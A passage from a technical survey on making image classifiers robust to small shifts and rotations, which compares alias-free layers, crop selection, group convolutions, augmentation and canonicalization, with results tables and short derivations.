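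With shifts that wrap around the edges, the method raised the consistency of ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet50, from 80.4% to 100% on ImageNet, and its accuracy from 64.9% to 67.1%. The only failures came in versions of the method that also used blurring, where a tie between two norms affected at most 10 of 50,000 images.

This guarantee, like others built into the layers, also holds for unfamiliar pictures. When Chaman and Dokmanić turned the CIFAR-10 test images upside down, consistency stayed at 100% for the network with the guarantee. It fell from 97.8% to 84.9% for a network trained on shifted copies and from 98.2% to 89.2% for one with blurring.

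The exact guarantee covers only shifts by whole pixels. If an image moves by half a pixel, every pixel takes a value between the old ones, so none of the new candidates match the old ones.

### Alias-free layers

Shifting an image by half a pixel means treating its pixels as samples of a smooth curve of brightness, moving the curve and sampling it again. A network is equivariant to such shifts only if every layer, including the nonlinear ones, avoids aliasing. Michaeli, Michaeli and Soudry (2023) achieved this in *Alias-Free Convnets* by replacing the usual nonlinear functions with polynomials.

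Squaring a wave shows why polynomials are suitable:

cos²(ωt) = ½ + ½ cos(2ωt).

Squaring a wave produces oscillations twice as fast as the original. A layer can represent them by interpolating extra values before squaring, then blurring away whatever is too fast for the original grid and returning to that grid. A polynomial of degree *d* multiplies the highest frequency by at most *d*, so a fixed number of extra values is enough. Michaeli and colleagues point out that nonlinear functions in general have no such limit. The sharp corner in ReLU produces arbitrarily fast oscillations. *UNet-AF* (2026) applies alias-free layers to U-Nets, which output images, so their output should shift with their input.

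Transformers need a further change. A vision transformer cuts a picture into square patches, often 16 pixels wide, and converts each patch into a list of numbers called a token. This step is also a form of downsampling, and a one-pixel shift changes the contents of every patch. Attention layers then mix information between tokens. Ordinary attention compares every pair of tokens and uses a nonlinear function called softmax to turn the resulting scores into positive weights that sum to one. This breaks equivariance to shifts by a fraction of a token.

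Michaeli and Soudry (2025), in *Alias-Free ViT*, avoided the problem with *cross-covariance attention*, which compares features instead of positions. They took it from an existing transformer called XCiT. Let X be a table with one row for each position and one column for each feature. The layer multiplies X by three matrices of weights to get tables Q, K and V, and outputs

V · softmax(KᵀQ / τ),

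where τ is a learned number and the columns of K and Q have been rescaled to length one. Each entry of KᵀQ comes from multiplying one column of K by one column of Q, position by position, and adding up the products. For the columns (1, 2, 0) and (3, 1, 5), leaving out the rescaling, the sum is 3 + 2 + 0 = 5. Shifting both by one step gives (0, 1, 2) and (5, 3, 1), and the sum is still 0 + 3 + 2 = 5.

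In general, a shift S of the input turns Q, K and V into SQ, SK and SV, because the weights act on every position in the same way. Then

(SK)ᵀ(SQ) = KᵀSᵀSQ = KᵀQ,

since shifting two columns together does not change the sum of their products. The output becomes SV · softmax(KᵀQ / τ), which is the old output shifted by S. Softmax does no harm here because the numbers it acts on do not change when the image moves.

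The proof must also cover shifts by a fraction of a token, because one pixel is a sixteenth of a patch's width. Michaeli and Soudry write each column of K and Q as a sum of waves. A shift changes the phase of each wave by the same amount in K and in Q, so the changes cancel in the product.

The rest of the network uses alias-free downsampling and has no position labels on its tokens. It keeps GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, because polynomials lowered the accuracy of the smaller version from 70.4% to 65.8%. Keeping GELU makes the network's invariance approximate. The table gives ImageNet results for shifts that wrap around. The worst-case columns cover 169 shifts, either up to six pixels in whole-pixel steps or up to three pixels in half-pixel steps.

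| Network | Clean accuracy | Consistency, whole pixels | Consistency, half pixels | Worst-case accuracy, whole pixels | Worst-case accuracy, half pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano, baseline | 70.4% | 83.7% | 82.0% | 50.9% | 52.9% |
| Nano, polyphase | 68.4% | 100.0% | 87.5% | 68.4% | 62.9% |
| Nano, alias-free | 70.5% | 99.2% | 98.7% | 69.9% | 69.5% |
| Small, baseline | 82.0% | 91.4% | 89.8% | 70.9% | 71.3% |
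| Small, polyphase | 81.3% | 100.0% | 94.0% | 81.3% | 78.2% |
| Small, alias-free | 81.8% | 99.5% | 99.4% | 81.3% | 81.1% |

The alias-free versions matched the baseline's accuracy and were hardly affected by either type of shift. The half-pixel worst-case test overstates the robustness of the polyphase networks. They give the same answer for any two shifts that differ by whole pixels, so the 169 shifts amount to only four different tests for them.

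The alias-free network's main drawback is its training time. On the same eight graphics processors, the small baseline trained in 69 hours, the polyphase version in 98 and the alias-free version in 487. Michaeli and Soudry blame the repeated conversions to waves and back, which current hardware handles inefficiently. The accuracy result also depends on the amount of data. When they trained the small alias-free network from scratch on three smaller datasets, it was 0.7 to 1.9 points less accurate than the baseline.

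### Cyclic shifts and camera shifts

All of these guarantees assume a *cyclic* shift, in which the column of pixels that leaves on one side reappears on the other. When a camera turns slightly, that column disappears and a new one enters from the scene. The lost column can't be recovered from the new image alone, so camera shifts are not a transformation group acting on images, and the proofs do not apply to them.

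The difference is one column in 224 for a typical ImageNet input, but Chaman and Dokmanić explain that each layer amplifies differences at the border and carries them further into the image. They also tested four networks on CIFAR-10 without wrap-around, shifting each image within a black border. With polyphase sampling, consistency was 92.5% to 95.2%, compared with 100% for cyclic shifts. Ordinary networks reached 88.9% to 91.4%.

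Cyclic shifts do occur in some real data. The left and right edges of a 360-degree panorama meet, so turning the camera produces a horizontal cyclic shift. *Probing CLIP's Comprehension of 360-Degree Textual and Visual Semantics* (2026) fine-tuned CLIP models, which score how well an image matches a text, on panoramas shifted by multiples of 32 pixels. After fine-tuning, the change in score stayed significantly below a preset limit for seven other shifts as well.

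### Three remedies under real one-pixel shifts

Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, compared large-scale training, alias-free layers and a changed input on camera-like shifts. They resized 1,000 ImageNet photographs to 256 pixels, cut a 224-pixel square from each and moved the square by one pixel. They used only photographs in which the object stayed fully inside every crop. For large-scale training, they tested DINOv2 and OpenCLIP, the latter trained on 2 billion image-caption pairs. For architecture, they tested the alias-free convolutional network. Their method for changing the input, *Robust Inference by Crop Selection*, runs the network on a smaller part of the picture, chosen by a fixed rule.

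They measured the share of images whose output stayed the same under every one-pixel shift. Unlike worst-case accuracy, this worst-case measure also counts wrong answers that don't change. For classification, the output was the class label. For retrieval, it was the most similar picture among 1,300 of the same class, according to the network's internal description of the image.

| Network | Accuracy | Same picture retrieved | Same label |
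|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 76.7% | 46.3% | 86.5% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 83.5% | 65.6% | 94.4% |
| OpenCLIP | 69.3% | 57.0% | 85.4% |
| DINOv2 | 84.1% | 62.4% | 93.5% |
| Alias-free convolutional network | 74.9% | 89.8% | 97.3% |
| OpenCLIP, crop selection | 67.8% | 95.2% | 97.9% |
| DINOv2, crop selection | 82.4% | 95.1% | 98.8% |

OpenCLIP's accuracy is not comparable with that of the other models, because Shifman and Weiss classified images by their nearest neighbours for OpenCLIP and used a trained classifier for the other models.

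DINOv2 and OpenCLIP were not stable despite their very large training sets. At least one shift of a single pixel changed the retrieved picture for 38% of images with DINOv2 and 43% with OpenCLIP. ConvNeXt-L, a convolutional network trained only on ImageNet, was slightly more stable than DINOv2 on both measures and nearly as accurate.

The retrieval test is strict because several of the 1,300 golf ball pictures may be almost equally similar to the query image, and a tiny change in the network's description can rank a different one first. Such a change may not matter to a user. The label figures are a better guide for ordinary classification. By that measure, DINOv2 failed on 6.5% of images and the alias-free network on 2.7%.

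Crop selection had the best scores in the table, but part of its advantage over alias-free layers comes from using DINOv2, a stronger network than the modified ConvNeXt-T that has the alias-free layers. With crop selection, an ordinary ConvNeXt-T kept the same retrieved picture for 94.3% of images and the same label for 97.9%, at an accuracy of 72.9%. Compared with the alias-free network, it kept the same retrieved picture clearly more often, showed no meaningful difference in keeping the same label, and was two points less accurate.

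The loss of accuracy from crop selection also varies by network. It was about 1.5 points for DINOv2 and OpenCLIP with the better of two selection rules, but 4.5 points for ConvNeXt-L and 5 for ConvNeXt-T. The selected crops in these tests were 140 pixels wide, so the network received only 39% of the picture's area.

### How crop selection works

The method takes an image *n* pixels wide, a crop width *k* and a fixed scoring function, and has four steps:

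1. Score every *k* × *k* crop of the image.
2. Discard each crop at the edge of the grid of positions, and each crop that does not score higher than its eight neighbours.
3. Select the remaining crop with the highest score.
4. Run the network on that crop alone.

The scoring function must depend only on the pixels inside the crop, so that the same crop gets the same score wherever it lies in the picture. It does not have to find the object. To illustrate this, Shifman and Weiss used a rule that multiplies the pixels by a fixed set of random numbers, adds up the products and keeps the remainder after a division. It worked about as well as their other rule, a "Mexican hat" filter that favours regions whose centre is brighter than their surroundings. The method needs no training and only one run of the network, and it is an approximate form of canonicalization for shifts.

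A counting argument gives the theoretical bound. There are m = n − k + 1 crop positions in each direction. Suppose an adversary may move the view by up to Δ pixels in each direction. All the possible views together then contain (m + 2Δ)² different crops, and (m − 2Δ)² of these appear in every view. If the highest-scoring crop of the whole collection is one of those shared crops, every view contains it and selects it, so the output cannot change. If the score behaves like a random number, the highest-scoring crop is equally likely to be anywhere, and therefore

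P(output never changes) ≥ ((m − 2Δ) / (m + 2Δ))².

With n = 224, k = 140 and Δ = 1, m is 85 and the bound is (83/87)², or 91.0%. The measured figures are higher because a network often gives the same output for two different crops. The bound falls to 42% for shifts of up to nine pixels.

This holds on average over many images but is not guaranteed for any particular one. It also assumes that the score does not depend on position, which may not be true of a filter that responds to bright regions.

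The bound also shows the trade-off in choosing *k*. Shifman and Weiss note that cropping the 256-pixel photographs to 224 pixels should lower accuracy very little, since classifiers normally receive crops of that size. But *m* would then be only 33, and the bound for one-pixel shifts would drop to (31/35)², or 78%.

For cyclic shifts, the method can include crops that wrap around the edges. Every shifted copy then contains the same *n*² crops, so the selection never changes unless crops tie. With this version, DINOv2 was 100% consistent under whole-pixel shifts and had an accuracy of 83.9%, compared with 84.1% without crop selection. The alias-free convolutional network reached 82.1% in the same comparison, but its guarantee also covers shifts by fractions of a pixel, which crop selection does not handle.

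### Tests on newer models

In *Phase Marginalization for Patch-Grid Instability in Vision Transformers*, Ercan (2026) tested DINOv2 and its successor DINOv3 on tasks that need an output for every pixel. Ercan ran each network four times, starting the patch grid at a different place each time, then realigned and averaged the four outputs. If the grid's position made no difference, averaging would gain nothing.

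Averaging improved the results a little. On ADE20K, a collection of photographs in which people have labelled every region, the average overlap between predicted and true regions rose from 43.8% to 45.2% for DINOv2 and from 48.8% to 49.6% for DINOv3. Accuracy at finding matching points in two photographs rose from 24.4% to 28.2% for DINOv2 and from 39.0% to 40.0% for DINOv3. The smaller gains for DINOv3 may mean that it is less sensitive to the grid, but Ercan measured only the benefit of averaging and did not measure how many outputs a one-pixel shift changes.

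Part of the benefit comes simply from averaging several runs. On street scenes, DINOv3 scored 52.9% with a single run, 53.2% when averaged over four ordinary shifted copies, and 53.5% when averaged over four evenly spaced grid positions. Four runs took about four times as long as one, and using sixteen instead of four improved the score by almost nothing.

Vision-language models also react to small shifts. Rosenfeld and colleagues showed that a cyclic shift of two pixels changed Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answer to whether a picture contained two monarch butterflies. In a systematic test, they moved each picture horizontally by 4, 8, 12 or 16 pixels in either direction. At least one of the eight shifts changed the answer for 19% of images with GPT-4o, 17% with Gemini 2.0 Flash, and 11% to 24% with five smaller open models. These figures cannot be compared directly with those for DINOv2 and OpenCLIP,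 because the shifts were larger than one pixel and the pictures came from a set of deliberately difficult questions.

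## Building rotation into the layers: group convolutions and when augmentation matches them

An ordinary convolution applies the same filter at every position, so when the image shifts, the output shifts with it. But a filter that responds strongly to a bright upper edge may hardly respond when the image is turned on its side. Cohen and Welling (2016), in *Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks*, solved this for quarter turns with the *group convolution*, which applies each filter at four orientations as well as at every position.

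### One filter at four orientations

A 2×2 filter might add the two values in the top row of a patch and ignore the bottom row. Rotating this filter clockwise in quarter turns gives three more filters, which add the values in the right column, the bottom row and the left column. The table shows the outputs of all four filters for a patch and for the same patch after a clockwise quarter turn.

| Patch (top row; bottom row) | Top | Right | Bottom | Left | Largest | Mean |
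|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 1; 0, 2 | 6 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0, 5; 2, 1 | 5 | 6 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 |

The original filter alone gives 6 for the first patch and 5 for the second. In the full list of responses, the turn only moves each number one place to the right, with the last wrapping round to the front, so the list is equivariant. The maximum and the mean don't depend on the order of the list, so they are invariant.

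The same holds for any image and any filter. Let x(p) be the image's value at pixel p, ψ the filter, and g a combination of a shift and a quarter turn. When g has moved and turned the filter, its response is

r(g) = Σₚ x(p) ψ(g⁻¹p).

If u turns the image, the value at p becomes x(u⁻¹p). Writing q for u⁻¹p, the new response is

Σₚ x(u⁻¹p) ψ(g⁻¹p) = Σ_q x(q) ψ(g⁻¹uq) = r(u⁻¹g).

The layer had already computed this number for the original image, at another position and orientation. The proof requires u to move every pixel exactly onto another pixel, which quarter turns do.

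### Keeping the orientations apart

Cohen and Welling's main design keeps the four responses separate until after the last convolution. Pooling over them after every layer would pass on only one invariant number per position and discard how the parts of an object are oriented relative to each other. Two strokes at a right angle could then produce the same numbers as two parallel strokes.

Filters in later layers therefore need a slice of weights for each incoming orientation. Turning a filter turns every slice and moves it to the next orientation. Suppose a filter covers a single position and has the weights 1, −1, 0, 0. Applied to the responses 6, 3, 2, 5, it gives 6 − 3 = 3. Moving the weights along one place at a time then gives 1, −3 and −1. For the turned patch, the four results are −1, 3, 1, −3, which is the same list moved along one place.

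ReLU preserves equivariance here because a turn changes only the order of the numbers. It changes the two lists to 3, 1, 0, 0 and 0, 3, 1, 0, which still differ only by a shift of one place. In the earlier example, ReLU broke equivariance because a half turn changed the signs of the numbers.

Cohen and Welling tested both designs on rotated MNIST, a set of 62,000 handwritten digits at random angles, with 10,000 for training, 2,000 for choosing the design and 50,000 for testing. An ordinary seven-layer network misclassified 5.03% of the test digits. Group convolutions with pooling after every layer lowered the error to 3.21%, and keeping the orientations apart lowered it to 2.28%, with roughly the same number of weights in each network. All three networks trained on digits at random angles, so exposure to rotation cannot explain the differences. *Differential invariants for SE(2)-equivariant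 networks* (2022) lists the best network's error as 2.84%, which is still clearly lower than the ordinary network's.

Adding rotated training data matters more when the original data is all upright. In *Differential invariants for SE(2)-equivariant networks*, the ordinary network trained on upright digits misclassified 67.9% of rotated digits without augmentation and 6.12% with it. A network built from combinations of image derivatives that do not change under rotation had an error of 2.49% without any augmentation, less than half that of the augmented ordinary network.

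Group convolutions also helped on CIFAR-10, where most objects are upright. Building quarter turns and reflections into a 44-layer network lowered its error from 9.45% to 6.46%. When training included flips and small shifts, the same change lowered the error from 5.61% to 4.94%. A plausible reason is that edges and corners occur at many orientations even in an upright picture, and the network no longer has to learn a separate filter for each.

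### What the extra orientations cost

Suppose an ordinary layer receives K grids of numbers, produces K grids, and uses filters n pixels wide. It has K²n² weights and performs the same number of multiplications at each position. A group convolution with C filters produces 4C grids, one for each filter and orientation. After the first layer, each filter needs weights for 4C incoming grids, so the layer has 4C²n² weights. It applies them at four orientations, which takes 16C²n² multiplications per position. The table compares three choices of C with the ordinary layer.

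| Number of filters C | Grids to store | Weights | Multiplications |
|---|---|---|---|
| K | 4 times | 4 times | 16 times |
| K/2 | 2 times | same | 4 times |
| K/4 | same | one quarter | same |

Cohen and Welling chose the middle row. On rotated MNIST, they replaced 20 ordinary filters per layer with 10 group filters, which produce 40 grids. The computational overhead they describe as negligible is that of turning the filters, which only rearranges their weights. The convolution itself takes as long as an ordinary one with the enlarged set of filters.

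Finer angles require even more memory and computation. With 16 orientations and the same number of weights as the ordinary layer, the network stores four times as many grids and performs 16 times as many multiplications.

### Finer angles and steerable filters

Turning a filter by 22.5 degrees moves its weights to points between the pixels. Interpolating them would distort the filter. *Steerable filters* avoid this because every rotated version is an exact combination of a few fixed filters. The simplest example measures how steeply brightness changes. If brightness rises at rate a to the right and at rate b upwards, then in the direction θ it rises at the rate

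a cos θ + b sin θ.

Two measurements therefore give the rate at every angle. If a is 3 and b is 4, the rate at 45 degrees is 4.95. If the pair (3, 4) is drawn as an arrow, turning the image turns the arrow, so the two numbers change but the arrow's length stays 5.

Filters with more detailed patterns use *circular harmonics*, which are waves running around a circle. If a pattern has m waves per full circle, turning the image by an angle α shifts the phase of the filter's response by mα and leaves its magnitude unchanged. This holds for every angle, at least for an idealised continuous image. In the rotated MNIST comparison in *Differential invariants for SE(2)-equivariant networks*, H-Net, a circular-harmonic network, had an error of 1.69% with 33,000 weights.

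Applying a nonlinear function such as ReLU between layers to the two numbers in (3, 4) separately would break equivariance, as in the earlier example. One solution is to apply the nonlinear function only to the arrow's length. Another is to calculate the response at, say, 16 evenly spaced angles and apply ReLU to that list. A turn by one of those angles then shifts the responses along the list, as in a group convolution, but equivariance is only approximate for angles in between.

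### Where exactness ends

An image is a grid of pixels, and only quarter turns map a square grid onto itself. Other angles require interpolation, so even a network with 16 built-in rotations handles those angles inexactly.

Gandikota and colleagues measured the effect on rotated MNIST, using steerable networks with 4 or 16 rotations. They rotated each test digit in one-degree steps. Some of their networks also had a canonicalization step.

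| Built-in rotations | Added remedy | Clean | Average | Worst-case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Canonicalization | 98.86% | 98.74% | 98.31% |
| 4 | Augmentation | 99.19% | 99.11% | 98.39% |
| 4 | Both | 98.99% | 98.90% | 98.60% |
| 16 | Canonicalization | 99.21% | 99.11% | 98.82% |
| 16 | Augmentation | 99.31% | 99.27% | 98.89% |
| 16 | Both | 99.28% | 99.23% | 99.04% |

Without augmentation, the network with 4 built-in rotations had a worst-case accuracy of 96.84%. Augmentation raised this by about 1.5 percentage points, so it still helps a network with built-in symmetry by covering the angles between the built-in ones. Among the augmented networks, going from 4 to 16 rotations roughly halved the gap between clean and worst-case accuracy, from 0.80 to 0.42 points.

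Adding canonicalization to augmentation narrowed the gap again but slightly lowered clean accuracy. Gandikota and colleagues attribute the drop to double interpolation, since their test rotates the digit once and canonicalization rotates it again.

A network that is invariant to half turns cannot tell a 6 from a 9 that is exactly the same shape rotated by 180 degrees. The scores are still high, so handwritten 6s and 9s evidently tend to differ in shape as well as orientation.

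Downsampling can break the guarantee even for quarter and half turns. If a layer pairs up a row of five pixels from the left, it pairs 1 with 2 and 3 with 4, and leaves out 5. After the image is rotated by a half turn, the layer pairs 5 with 4 and 3 with 2, and leaves out 1. Padding the image to a suitable size prevents this.

### Full-range augmentation against built-in quarter turns

*Rotation Equivariant Mamba for Vision Tasks* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) extends the design to another kind of network, Mamba, which processes its input as a sequence and updates an internal state at each step. VMamba, an existing version of Mamba for images, cuts a picture into patches and processes them along four paths across the grid.

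Rotating an image changes the order in which Mamba reads its patches. Suppose the top row contains patches a and b, and the bottom row contains d and c. Reading row by row gives a, b, d, c. After a clockwise quarter turn, the top row contains d and a, and the bottom row contains c and b, so the order becomes d, a, c, b. Because Mamba's state depends on the order, the two sequences can produce unrelated outputs.

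Zhao and colleagues' version, EQ-VMamba, keeps a separate set of features for each of the four orientations and processes each set along its own path. The paths are quarter turns of one another, so a quarter turn of the picture produces the same four sequences on different paths. Because the paths share their weights, the outputs switch paths in the same way, and averaging over the orientations at the end makes the label invariant to quarter turns.

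They trained small versions of both networks on ImageNet-100, a set of about 130,000 training photographs in 100 classes, with four ranges of random rotation. They then tested each network on upright photographs and on photographs rotated by 90, 180 and 270 degrees. EQ-VMamba had the same accuracy at all four angles, so the table gives one figure for it.

| Rotation in training | VMamba, 0° | VMamba, 90° | VMamba, 180° | VMamba, 270° | EQ-VMamba, all four |
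|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.96% | 76.44% | 74.86% | 76.84% | 88.54% |
| Up to 30° either way | 87.80% | 77.82% | 75.72% | 76.96% | 88.58% |
| Up to 120° either way | 86.52% | 84.20% | 79.12% | 83.28% | 88.44% |
| Up to 180° either way | 86.50% | 85.34% | 85.18% | 85.00% | 88.48% |

Full-range augmentation cut VMamba's loss of accuracy on upside-down photographs from 13.1 points to 1.3. But its accuracy still varied between the four angles, and fell by 1.5 points on upright photographs. EQ-VMamba's accuracy was the same at all four angles, and full-range augmentation lowered it by only 0.06 points. Since quarter turns make no difference to EQ-VMamba, training it on the full circle amounts to training it on tilts of up to 45 degrees either way, which may be why its accuracy fell less.

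EQ-VMamba has 10 million weights, compared with VMamba's 30 million, and performs about the same number of arithmetic operations, but Zhao and colleagues report that it runs about 1.2 times slower. Its rotation guarantee also fails for some image sizes. On PASCAL VOC, where the task is to label every pixel, rotating the images lowered the average overlap between predicted and true regions from 64.5% to 63.2%. On Cityscapes, where the image size is suitable, rotating the images did not change the overlap.

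### What augmentation asks of a network

Built-in symmetry clearly did better than augmentation in these tests, but it is less clear which difference between the two methods explains this. Chen and colleagues help to answer this by describing augmentation as averaging over an input's orbit, the set of its transformed copies. The augmented loss is the mean of L(f(gx), y) over g. Replacing x with another member of its orbit only changes the order of the copies, so the mean stays the same. The loss therefore depends only on the orbit and the label, and it doesn't matter which version of an object the photographer captured.

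The objective is symmetric, but the trained network need not be. An architecture that averages its outputs over the orbit calculates f̄(x), the mean of f(gx), and then the loss of that mean. Augmentation instead takes the mean of the separate losses. For squared error, the two are related by

mean of (f(gx) − y)² = (f̄(x) − y)² + mean of (f(gx) − f̄(x))².

Suppose the correct output is 1 and the network gives 0 and 2 for the two members of an orbit. The averaged output is 1, so the architecture's loss is zero. The augmentation loss is 1, all from the last term, which measures how much the outputs for the copies differ. Augmentation therefore contains a penalty similar to the one that Yang and colleagues added explicitly for small rotations, though it applies only to the training examples.

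In some simple problems, augmentation gives the same answer as a constraint. Chen and colleagues consider estimating the mean of a normal distribution from one observation, when flipping the sign of the data should make no difference. A normal distribution has this symmetry only if its mean is zero, so a constrained estimate must be zero. If the observation is 1.7, the ordinary estimate is 1.7. Augmentation adds −1.7 as a second data point, so the estimate becomes zero too. They also prove that the two methods don't always agree, and that augmentation sometimes uses the data less efficiently than a constraint does.

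They prove more generally that averaging a model's outputs over an input's orbit (all its transformed versions) never raises the expected loss if the loss is convex and every transformed example is exactly as probable as the original. The bias stays the same and the variance does not increase. If the data are only approximately symmetric, averaging introduces some bias, which can outweigh the reduction in variance.

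Studies disagree on how much the choice matters for large networks. Huang, Flinth and Gerken (2026), in *Boosting Data Augmentation with Stochastic Weight Averaging*, cite one study in which large augmented models matched equivariant ones on spherical images, and another in which equivariant models did better at every compute budget.

### Adding the average at test time

*Measuring the Symmetry-Data Exchange Rate* (Adly, 2026) compares the methods on a small artificial task whose symmetry is known exactly. The inputs are points in a ring, and the label alternates between two classes around it, like the petals of a flower and the gaps between them. With n petals, a rotation by 360/n degrees leaves every correct label unchanged. Each network has only 1,185 weights, and 5% of the labels are deliberately wrong.

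Adly tested training sets of 50 to 6,400 examples to find how many each design needed to reach 80% accuracy with at least three of five random seeds. The equivariant design runs a small network on all n rotated copies of a point and averages the outputs. The augmented design also trains on all n copies but runs on only one at test time. The table gives the results of a replication with new seeds, which also tested the augmented design with averaging at test time.

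| Petals | Equivariant | Augmented, one copy at test time | Augmented, averaged at test time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 3 | 50 | 3,200 | 50 |
| 4 | 50 | not reached | 50 |
| 6 | 100 | not reached | 100 |
| 8 | 800 | not reached | 800 |
| 12 | 1,600 | not reached | 1,600 |

With averaging at test time, augmentation had exactly the same accuracy as the equivariant design, down to the last bit, throughout training. This is more a matter of algebra than a discovery about learning. Adly's augmented design averages the outputs for the n copies before calculating the loss, so both designs train on the loss of the mean. When the augmented design also averages at test time, the two perform the same computation.

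The same detail makes the failure of augmentation alone less informative. If a network gives scores of −1 and 5 for two copies of a point whose correct score is positive, the training loss is low because it is calculated from the mean, which is 2. A test on the first copy alone still gives the wrong answer. Ordinary augmentation calculates a separate loss for each copy and would have penalised the −1. The experiment therefore shows that a network trained on the mean score needs the mean at test time, but not that ordinary augmentation would fail on this task.

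Adly points out that the match applies only when the equivariant design averages its final outputs. Group convolutions also combine information from different orientations inside the network. Zhao and colleagues tested whether this matters by building a version of VMamba that runs on four rotated copies of each image, averages the outputs, and trains on the loss of that average. They halved the network's width to match EQ-VMamba's computation. It reached 84.5% on ImageNet-100, compared with 88.6% for EQ-VMamba. A wider version, with as many weights as EQ-VMamba, reached 85.5% but used more computation. Both designs have the same guarantee for quarter turns, so the difference comes from how well they use their computation. Zhao and colleagues attribute it to the averaged network processing its four copies separately.

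### Building in the wrong group

Adly also built networks that average over the right number of rotated copies but space them at 0.7 times the correct angle. With two petals, the copies are 126 degrees apart instead of 180. The network then averages its outputs for a point in the middle of a petal and a point in a gap, which should have opposite labels.

Adly scored each design by how its saving in training examples, relative to an unconstrained network, changes with the number of petals. A score of 1 means that doubling the petals doubles the saving, as theory predicts for the correct group. A negative score means that the design needs more examples relative to the unconstrained network as petals are added. The equivariant design scored 1.28 and the wrong-group design −0.77.

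The evidence that the wrong group is worse than the right one is fairly strong, since the 95% interval for the difference between their scores runs from 0.79 to 3.26. According to Adly's abstract, the wrong group is also worse than no constraint. The estimated difference is in that direction, but its interval runs from −1.93 to 1.48, which includes zero, so the experiment does not establish this.

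The size of the benefit from the right group is also uncertain. With 12 petals, the unconstrained network needed 6,400 examples in the main run, while the equivariant design needed 400 in that run but 1,600 in the replication. An interval that accounts for variation between seeds runs from −0.63 to 1.72. A test with more closely spaced training sizes gave a score of −0.82, with an even wider interval. Even a precise figure for points in a plane and such small networks would be of little use in estimating how many fewer training photographs a large network would need.

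### Averages over weights instead of inputs

There is another way to make augmentation produce an equivariant function, which is to average over many settings of the weights. For networks such as convolutional ones, turning the input has the same effect as turning the weights the other way. In the first example of this section, the top-row filter gives 5 on the turned patch. Turning that filter back by a quarter turn makes it the left-column filter, which also gives 5 on the original patch. In symbols,

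f(gx; θ) = g f(x; g⁻¹θ),

where g⁻¹θ stands for the weights θ turned back.

Suppose the random starting weights are equally likely to be θ or any rotated version of θ. Full augmentation gives all these versions the same loss, so training does not make any of them more likely than the others. The average over all trained networks is therefore equivariant.

This idea underlies the theorem about wide ensembles mentioned earlier, which Gerken and Kessel proved in *Emergent Equivariance in Deep Ensembles*. The result is exact only for an infinite ensemble of infinitely wide networks, so a real ensemble approximates it. Each member also needs its own training run.

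Dong, Flinth and Gerken (2026), in *Equivariance and Augmentation for Bayesian Neural Networks*, replace the separate runs with one. A Bayesian neural network learns a probability distribution over its weights, for instance a mean and a spread for each one. To make a prediction, it draws several sets of weights and averages their outputs. Dong and colleagues prove that this average is equivariant throughout training under these conditions:

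- The group is finite, and training uses every transformation of every example.
- Both the prior, which describes the weights before any data, and the distribution at the start of training are symmetric.
- Turning any distribution that the network can represent gives another that it can represent. Independent normal distributions satisfy this for quarter turns, which only swap weights.
- Training uses plain gradient descent. The popular optimiser AdamW rescales the updates in a way that, according to Dong and colleagues, violates the theorem's conditions.

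The theorem describes the average over infinitely many draws. The error from averaging only T draws is proportional to 1/√T, so halving it takes four times as many runs of the network.

One experiment tested quarter turns on FashionMNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing, using 5,000 training images in all four orientations. Augmentation from ordinary starting weights, which do not satisfy the symmetry condition, gave 79.0% accuracy, and 92.7% of predictions agreed with the most common prediction among the four turns of the same picture. The best alternative first trained a network with a quarter as many channels, then filled the full-sized network with turned copies of its filters. When this expansion took place after 20 of the 500 rounds of training, accuracy was 80.4% and agreement was 96.6%. The copies are arranged as in a group convolution, so the most successful form of augmentation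 still used the architecture it was meant to replace, but only to set the full-sized network's starting weights, which further training was free to change.

More training data also reduces equivariance error. In a separate test, increasing the training set from 500 to 50,000 images lowered one measure of this error from 0.057 to 0.033 with a symmetric prior and from 0.088 to 0.035 with a prior that was not symmetric. The choice of prior therefore mattered much less with the larger set.

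Huang and colleagues studied an average that takes even less compute. *Stochastic weight averaging* averages the weights from several points late in a single training run into one network, which has to be run only once per prediction. Near the end of training, the weights fluctuate around a good solution because the examples used at each step are chosen at random. Some of these fluctuations make the network less equivariant, and averaging partly cancels them.

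Their theorem assumes a finite group, a network that has already trained well, and infinite width. It also models the late fluctuations as a random process that keeps pulling the weights back towards a centre. Under these assumptions, averaging improves equivariance by more than the general improvement in the loss would explain, but it does not make the network exactly equivariant. Huang and colleagues found the predicted improvement for rotated images on five datasets, with networks including convolutional ones and transformers. They also found it when classifying molecules rotated in three dimensions, although the group of such rotations is infinite, so the theorem does not cover it.

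## Turning a picture through a full circle: the remedies on one test

Training, built-in invariance and changed inputs are hard to compare across studies that use different images and ranges of angles. Gandikota and colleagues tested all three on the same images. They rotated every test picture through a full circle in one-degree steps and measured worst-case accuracy over the 360 versions.

They used three collections of photographs. On CIFAR-10, they trained an 18-layer network from scratch. On HAM10000, a set of skin lesion photographs, and CUB-200, a set of 11,788 bird photographs, they fine-tuned networks already trained on ImageNet. Birds and most CIFAR-10 objects have a usual upright position, but skin lesions do not. Each figure from these tests is the mean of five training runs.

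### Finding the angle from the gradient

Gandikota and colleagues' own method, *orbit mapping*, is a canonicalization with a fixed formula. It turns each picture until its average gradient points straight up. The gradient at a point is an arrow in the direction brightness rises fastest, and it is longer where the rise is steeper.

Write u(z) for the brightness at point z, and let R be a rotation about the centre of the picture. The rotated picture is v(z) = u(R⁻¹z), because each point takes its brightness from the place that the rotation moved there. The chain rule gives

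∇v(z) = R ∇u(R⁻¹z).

Adding up these arrows along a circle around the centre, and writing w for R⁻¹z, gives

∫ ∇v(z) dz = R ∫ ∇u(R⁻¹z) dz = R ∫ ∇u(w) dw.

The last step works because a rotation maps the circle onto itself. The average gradient therefore turns by exactly the same angle as the picture. If its components are a to the right and b upwards, its direction φ satisfies

cos φ = a / √(a² + b²) and sin φ = b / √(a² + b²),

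and an anticlockwise turn of 90° − φ makes it point up.

For example, if the average gradient points at 30 degrees, the method turns the picture by 60 degrees. If someone has already turned the picture by 45 degrees, the gradient points at 75 degrees and the method adds only 15. The total turn is 60 degrees in both cases, so the network receives the same picture.

A digital picture has brightness values only at its pixels. The program therefore blurs the picture slightly, interpolates between the pixels, and adds up the gradients along two circles with radii of 5% and 40% of the picture's width.

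### Learning the angle

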